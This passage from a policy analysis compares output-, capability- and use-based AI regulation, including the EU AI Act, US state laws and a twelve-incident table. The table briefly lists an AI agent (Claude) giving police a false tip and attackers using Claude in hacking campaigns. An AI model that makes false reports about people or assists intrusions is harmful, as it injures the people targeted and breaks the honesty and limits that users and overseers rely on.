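The 2026 amendment banned systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since 2 December. The European Parliament and Council describe the images as sexual violence, and breaches can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026).

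Providers may not sell a system intended to make such material, or a general image generator if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. These safeguards include filters, training the system to refuse, and ways to report abuse. Organisations that use AI break the ban only if they use it to make such material, so producing an image by accident does not break it.

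The ban covers only generated or altered material, but whether a provider violates it depends on the provider's intent and what it did to prevent abuse. The amendment states that it should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to make images, so it isn't a capability rule either.

The Act's ban on images made without consent covers realistic depictions of intimate body parts or explicit sexual activity. It does not cover cartoons, or realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible, so a fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini would generally be lawful under the Act. The Act also puts no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. If a teenager uses an app to undress a classmate in a photo, the Act applies to the app's provider, and any case against the teenager has to rest on other laws.

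### Use-based law in American states

Several American states regulate AI by use, but they disagree about what makes a use unlawful. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI in these decisions. A Texas law that took effect the same day prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate, and a difference in outcomes isn't enough to prove intent.

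The difference could decide many cases about scoring systems. If an employer's software rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men because of a flaw nobody noticed, the Illinois test covers it and the Texas test probably doesn't. The same is true of most biased scores, since they usually result from poor data or a badly chosen target.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 on AI that contributes to "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Companies complained about the burden, and lawmakers postponed the law. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower one, due to apply from January 2027, that mainly requires telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review.

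California has rules of all three kinds. Its AI Transparency Act requires companies with popular image, video and audio generators to embed hidden marks in the content and offer a free detection tool. SB 53 applies to models above its compute threshold. Employment regulations in force since October 2025 cover discrimination through automated decisions in hiring. A company that builds a very large model and sells it both as an image generator and as a recruitment tool could have duties under all three.

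### The argument for regulating uses

Jennifer Wang and colleagues argue that rules should normally target how a system is used and what results from that use. Lawyers call this approach technology-neutral because the rules apply regardless of how the system works. A ban on discrimination in lending applies equally to a loan officer, a credit score and a chatbot, and it doesn't become outdated when banks change their software.

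They think this matters especially for generative AI because its uses have so little in common. Predictive systems for hiring, lending and choosing tenants raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, so one set of duties can suit them all. A language model may write children's stories, draft contracts or produce code, and each use causes different problems. A rule for all generative AI can therefore rely on little except technical features such as model size, and the result is "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

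The most serious objection to use-based rules is that they may apply too late. A general-purpose model has no particular use when its developer finishes it, and punishing someone who has used it to cause a disaster comes too late to prevent the harm. Jennifer Wang and colleagues accept this objection and allow technical triggers under three conditions: technology-neutral rules must be demonstrably impractical for the risk; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits must outweigh its harms.

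They give generative AI's possible role in biological attacks as one candidate for technical rules, and compare it with nuclear power, where regulators impose such rules instead of waiting for accidents. Another candidate is requiring image generators to filter out sexual images of real people, since abusers can make such images immediately, cheaply and in large numbers. They also cite arguments for banning facial recognition outright, as some state and local governments have done. Facial recognition only returns labels, so their conditions can justify technical rules for a discriminative system as well as a generative one.

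Their conditions may be hard to apply to disasters that have never happened. A regulator has to decide whether an attack is "plausible" before there are any cases, and people who disagree about AI risk will disagree about that too. The conditions require lawmakers to give reasons for a technical trigger but do not specify how much evidence is enough.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues describe the mutated crops that escape the EU's law on genetic modification as "perverse innovation", the law professor Dan Burk's term for products that obey a rule's text while defeating its purpose. This simplifies the history, because plant breeders had used chemicals and radiation for decades before that law, and lawmakers deliberately exempted these older methods. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that newer mutation techniques without a long safety record do fall under the law.

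The example is therefore better evidence that a technical rule can treat risk inconsistently than that companies invent ways around it. It is still a problem that two crops with the same altered trait can face very different requirements. A rule that covers only generative systems would be just as inconsistent, because it would apply to a score from a generative system but not to an identical score from another kind of system.

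Jennifer Wang and colleagues also recommend looking beyond AI to every step that leads to a harm. Making a biological weapon takes an idea, a genetic sequence, materials, a laboratory, and the skill to grow and spread the organism. AI might help a lot with the early steps and much less with the physical ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that regulators identify the obstacles at each step and the existing rules that depend on them, then check whether AI is removing any of the obstacles. If redacting methods from scientific papers no longer keeps knowledge from attackers, for example, controls on materials become more important. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders for dangerous sequences whether the customer got them from a chatbot, a specialised biology model or a textbook.

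## Which kind of rule would have covered the recorded incidents?

Most of the documented harms happened where no AI law applied, so nobody can observe how the three kinds of rule would have performed. One can still ask whether each rule would have put the system under extra scrutiny before the harm. A fair comparison needs a fixed set of cases, fixed wording for the rules, and the assumption that each rule was already in force when and where the harm happened.

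### Three rules and twelve cases

The output-based rule puts heavier duties only on generative systems. The capability-based rule puts them on models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or that reach a dangerous level in their developer's own tests. The use-based rule consists of the AI Act's eight original bans and its high-risk uses and products, as amended in July 2026. It leaves out the ban on "nudification" because lawmakers adopted that ban after the Grok episode, so including it would not fairly test whether the rule would have covered Grok.

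| Case | Output-based rule | Capability-based rule | Use-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search behind Kimberlee Williams's arrest | No: a label | No: narrow system | Yes: identifying suspects |
| Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg | No: a label | No: narrow system | No: left to vehicle law |
| Dutch childcare benefits model | No: a score | No: narrow system | Yes: public benefits |
| ImpactPro healthcare score | No: a score | No: narrow system | Unclear: depends on who uses it |
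| Enhanced video in Washington v. Puloka | No: an altered copy | No: narrow system | No: enhancement is not listed |
| TruDi surgical navigation (alleged injuries) | No: an altered copy | No: narrow system | Yes: medical device |
| Molly Russell's feeds | No: a ranking | No: narrow system | No: feeds are not listed |
| Arup video call | Yes | Probably not: such tools are usually small | No: not a listed use |
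| Grok's sexualised images | Yes | Probably: large language model | Unclear: general chatbot |
| Invented citations in Mata v. Avianca | Yes | Probably not: older, smaller model | Unclear: general chatbot |
| Sewell Setzer's companion chatbot | Yes | Probably not: no published figure | No: companionship is not listed |
| Claude's false tip to the police | Yes | Unclear: no published figure | Unclear: general model |

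If "probably" counts as an answer, the output-based rule misses seven cases and the capability-based rule misses ten or eleven. The use-based rule misses five to nine, depending on how the unclear entries are counted.

The output-based rule covers five cases because the set contains five generative systems, counting the agent. It would have covered them even if they had been harmless, so its total depends on how the cases were chosen. The cases it misses are more informative, because they include the Dutch scandal and the six months Williams spent in jail.

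The twelve incidents are varied but are not a random sample. The enhancement cases are weaker than the others because a judge kept the Puloka video from the jury and no court has ruled on whether TruDi injured anyone. A rule that covered an incident also might not have prevented it. TruDi was already a regulated medical device in the United States, and labeling the Dutch model high-risk would not have abolished the rule that let officials reclaim a family's entire benefit.

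### How the AI Act sorts these cases

The Act's wording leaves many borderline cases, so the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) work through examples. The guidelines are not binding, and the final version is due by the end of 2026.

In an example close to Williams's case, software that identifies a burglary suspect from a security camera picture is high-risk. Unlocking a phone with one's face is not, because the owner takes part and the phone only confirms who he is. This distinction can produce odd results. Cameras in a stadium's walls that help identify troublemakers after a match are high-risk, but a face scanner at the entrance that picks out banned fans is not, because people step in front of it. A false match at the gate could still turn away an innocent fan.

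The draft also classes software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk, even if an official then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. But it does not count tax relief as a benefit. If the Dutch state had helped parents through lower taxes, the same model might not have been classed as high-risk.

ImpactPro is harder to classify. The list covers decisions about who gets healthcare services, but only those made by or on behalf of a public authority. The draft's examples include ranking people for home-care hours. The same score could therefore be high-risk in a public health service but not at a private insurer, unless it also counts as a medical device.

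The Act treats medical devices and cars differently, although AI in both can be high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* reproduces the Act's two lists of regulated products. Medical devices are in Section A, where the high-risk duties apply in full. Motor vehicles are in Section B, where almost none of those duties apply directly and vehicle law governs them instead. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B.

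The European Parliament's text of May 2023 listed the recommender systems of very large platforms as high-risk, according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, but negotiators rejected the idea, as MLex's *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* reports. The draft guidelines also leave general feeds out of the category for influencing elections, while acknowledging that they can affect political opinions, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*.

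The Act's ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities might apply to a feed or a companion chatbot that seriously harms a teenager. But such a ban requires no inspection before release, and a regulator would have to show that the system's objective or effect was to distort the child's behaviour.

General chatbots are the largest source of uncertainty. According to the European Commission, a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that users set such a tool's intended purpose by choosing what to do with it. The Act's definition refers to the use that the provider intends, which favours the Commission's reading. Even if general chatbots counted as high-risk, this would have brought limited protection in these cases, because the duties would concern uses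 such as hiring and credit, not undressing strangers in photos.

The Act exempts military AI, so if investigators found that AI had misidentified the Iranian school, the use-based rule would not have covered the most serious case.

### Swapping two cases

Replacing two of the twelve cases can change the ranking of the rules. The table gives the number of misses for each rule. Where it gives a range, the lower figure counts every unclear case as covered and the higher counts every unclear case as missed.

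| Set of cases | Output-based | Capability-based | Use-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original twelve | 7 | 10–11 | 5–9 |
| Williams's arrest and the Dutch scandal replaced by the crisps incident and Robodebt | 7 | 10–11 | 7–11 |
| Arup and the invented citations replaced by Workday and Britain's benefit-claims tool | 9 | 10–11 | 4–7 |
| Arup and the invented citations replaced by the two hacking campaigns that used Claude | 7 | 8–9 | 4–9 |

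The use-based rule does poorly in the second row because no listed use seems to fit a school's weapons detector and Robodebt was not an AI system under the Act's definition. The last row depends on the assumption that the attackers used models above the compute threshold, which is likely but unconfirmed.

No swap makes the capability-based rule cover most of the cases, and none makes the output-based rule cover a false arrest or a false debt. The ranking of the output-based and use-based rules is much less stable, so these totals don't show that use-based rules cover more incidents in general.

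### Harmless systems that each rule would catch

A rule that covered every AI system would miss none of the incidents, so it also matters whether a rule covers systems that pose little risk. The output-based rule would cover an app that drafts thank-you letters, a keyboard that suggests the end of a sentence and a program that draws party invitations.

The capability-based rule would cover a very large model that its developer sells only for translating product manuals. It would cover fewer harmless systems because few companies train models that large. Mengesha and colleagues say that the Californian and New York laws on advanced models apply to only a handful of developers.

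The use-based rule covers some harmless systems even on the Commission's own reading. The draft classes software as high-risk if it finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive by face or voice. A mistake would usually give a journalist the wrong clip.

The Act's exceptions remove some other false alarms. For instance, they exempt a tool that checks whether a probation officer has filled in every box on a form, and a tool that polishes the wording of a manager's finished promotion report.

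False alarms can't be counted the way misses can. Incident databases don't record uses that go well, such as an ordinary thank-you letter, and nobody keeps a register of all the systems each rule would cover.

### Deciding the class, agreeing on it and escaping it

Developers can easily apply the capability-based rule because they know how much compute they used, but it is much harder for anyone else to apply. All five generative cases in the table depend on compute figures the companies never published or on guesses about which tool the criminals used.

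Output type is easy to determine for a credit score or a chatbot and hard for Whisper or a photo editor that can undress people. Use can be hard to determine when one product has many uses, but the draft guidelines remove a problem with the EU's distinction between recommendations and decisions, which is that a provider has to predict whether officials will really check the software's suggestions. Under the guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a use is on the list and matters only as evidence that the software does a minor task, such as preparing a file.

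People can still classify the same incident differently. Two experts agreed only moderately on the AI Act risk level of ten incidents, and MIT found that 57% of language models' errors were too low and 43% too high. *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of incidents from the news, assigns each one of four AI Act risk levels. Counting its entries would be a much bigger test than twelve cases, but the result would be only as reliable as the labels. No one seems to have measured whether people agree on output type. They would probably agree on it more often than on risk level, except for mixed systems such as Grok.

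Companies can escape the output-based rule by having a generative model write the material in advance, and the capability-based rule by training a small model on a large one's answers. The draft guidelines block several ways around the use-based rule:

- A line in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses does not help if the sales material promotes them.
- A company cannot split a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission assesses the parts together, including linked AI agents.
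- A public authority cannot avoid the rule by outsourcing the work to a private firm.

Switching technique can still take a system outside the Act, though, because the Act covers only AI. According to the draft, an online quiz that matches voters to parties is high-risk if it is an AI system, but a quiz with fixed scoring is not an AI system, even though both could give a voter the same advice. A welfare office could likewise avoid the Act by replacing a learned model with a few crude rules, which might make its decisions worse. Lawmakers could close this gap by regulating all automated decisions about benefits, just as general discrimination law already covers decisions however people make them.

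### Combining the rules

Each kind of rule misses cases that another would catch, so an obvious response is to combine them. The table starts with the use-based rule and adds one part at a time.

| Scheme | Misses among the twelve | Newly covered | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-based rule alone | 5–9 | | Paperwork for some harmless systems |
| Plus the capability-based rule | 5–8 | Grok | Testing and reporting by a few large developers |
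| Plus disclosure and marking of AI output | 3–4 | Arup, the companion chatbot, the invented citations and the false tip | Marks on vast amounts of harmless material |
| Plus vehicle and platform law | 1–2 | The Uber car and Molly Russell's feeds | Several regulators with overlapping duties |

The falling totals overstate how much the added rules help. Adding a rule can never increase the number of missed incidents, and disclosure would have done little in some of the incidents it newly covers. The criminals who deceived Arup's employee had no reason to label their video. Character.AI already told users that its characters were not real, and the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca knew they were using ChatGPT. Disclosure mostly helps when honest companies publish material that might mislead people.

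The capability-based rule adds only one case here, and its duties on catastrophic risk would have been poorly suited to finding that Grok undressed people in images. It is worth including because rare, severe harm, such as a large cyberattack, is possible. It also applies before anyone has chosen a use for a model, when a use-based rule has little to assess.

Platform law adds a different trigger, a service's reach. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Board for Digital Services, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations*, 2026). These companies must assess the risks from the design, operation and use of their services. Instagram would almost certainly have met that threshold in 2017.

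A rule based on reach suits feeds, whose harm may be spread thinly over many users. Small services, such as a forum for sexual deepfakes with a few hundred thousand users, would escape its strictest duties. The rule could also cover chatbots. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 119 AI systems as intermediary services under the Digital Services Act* reproduces a passage under which a chatbot that searches the whole web may count as a search engine.

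When rules overlap, companies may do the same work twice, or each regulator may assume another is responsible. Recital 118 of the AI Act deals with duplication by presuming that AI built into a very large platform meets the Act's corresponding duties if the platform follows the Digital Services Act. The presumption doesn't hold for significant risks that the Digital Services Act leaves out, and a company and two regulators could easily disagree about which risks those are.

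### Can past incidents test rules for new harms?

Supporters of capability-based rules can object that this comparison is unfair. Those rules are meant to prevent disasters that have not happened, so they will look useless against a list of past incidents whether or not they work.

The objection is right about rare events, because four years without a disaster alone would rule out only very high yearly risks. If AI had a fixed 50% chance each year of helping cause a disaster, four years would still pass without one about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

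The ten or eleven misses are therefore a reason not to rely on frontier thresholds for the harms already on record, but no reason to abolish them. Those harms continue while lawmakers prepare for worse ones. The absence of worse harms from the record doesn't support any particular threshold either. Supporters need other evidence, such as tests in which models attack simulated networks, and real campaigns that stopped short of disaster.

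The objection also applies to use-based rules, because lawmakers mostly list the uses they have heard about. The AI Act has a procedure for updating its list, and the Commission can add a use before it has caused harm. According to the text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, the Commission must consider whether a system has already caused harm or raised significant concerns, how many people it could affect, and how easily they could reverse the outcome.

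However, the Commission can add uses only within the Act's eight existing areas, such as employment and policing. None of them obviously fits a companion chatbot or an ordinary social media feed, so adding either would probably take a new law. An output-based rule would cover a new kind of chatbot from launch if the chatbot generated text, and a capability-based rule would do so if it used a large enough model.

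Future incidents can provide a fairer test than past ones, because nobody can write the rules to fit them. A regulator could fix the wording of each rule on 1 January, then score it a year later using only incidents that happened during that year. The scores would be provisional at first, because the databases add many incidents long after they happen.
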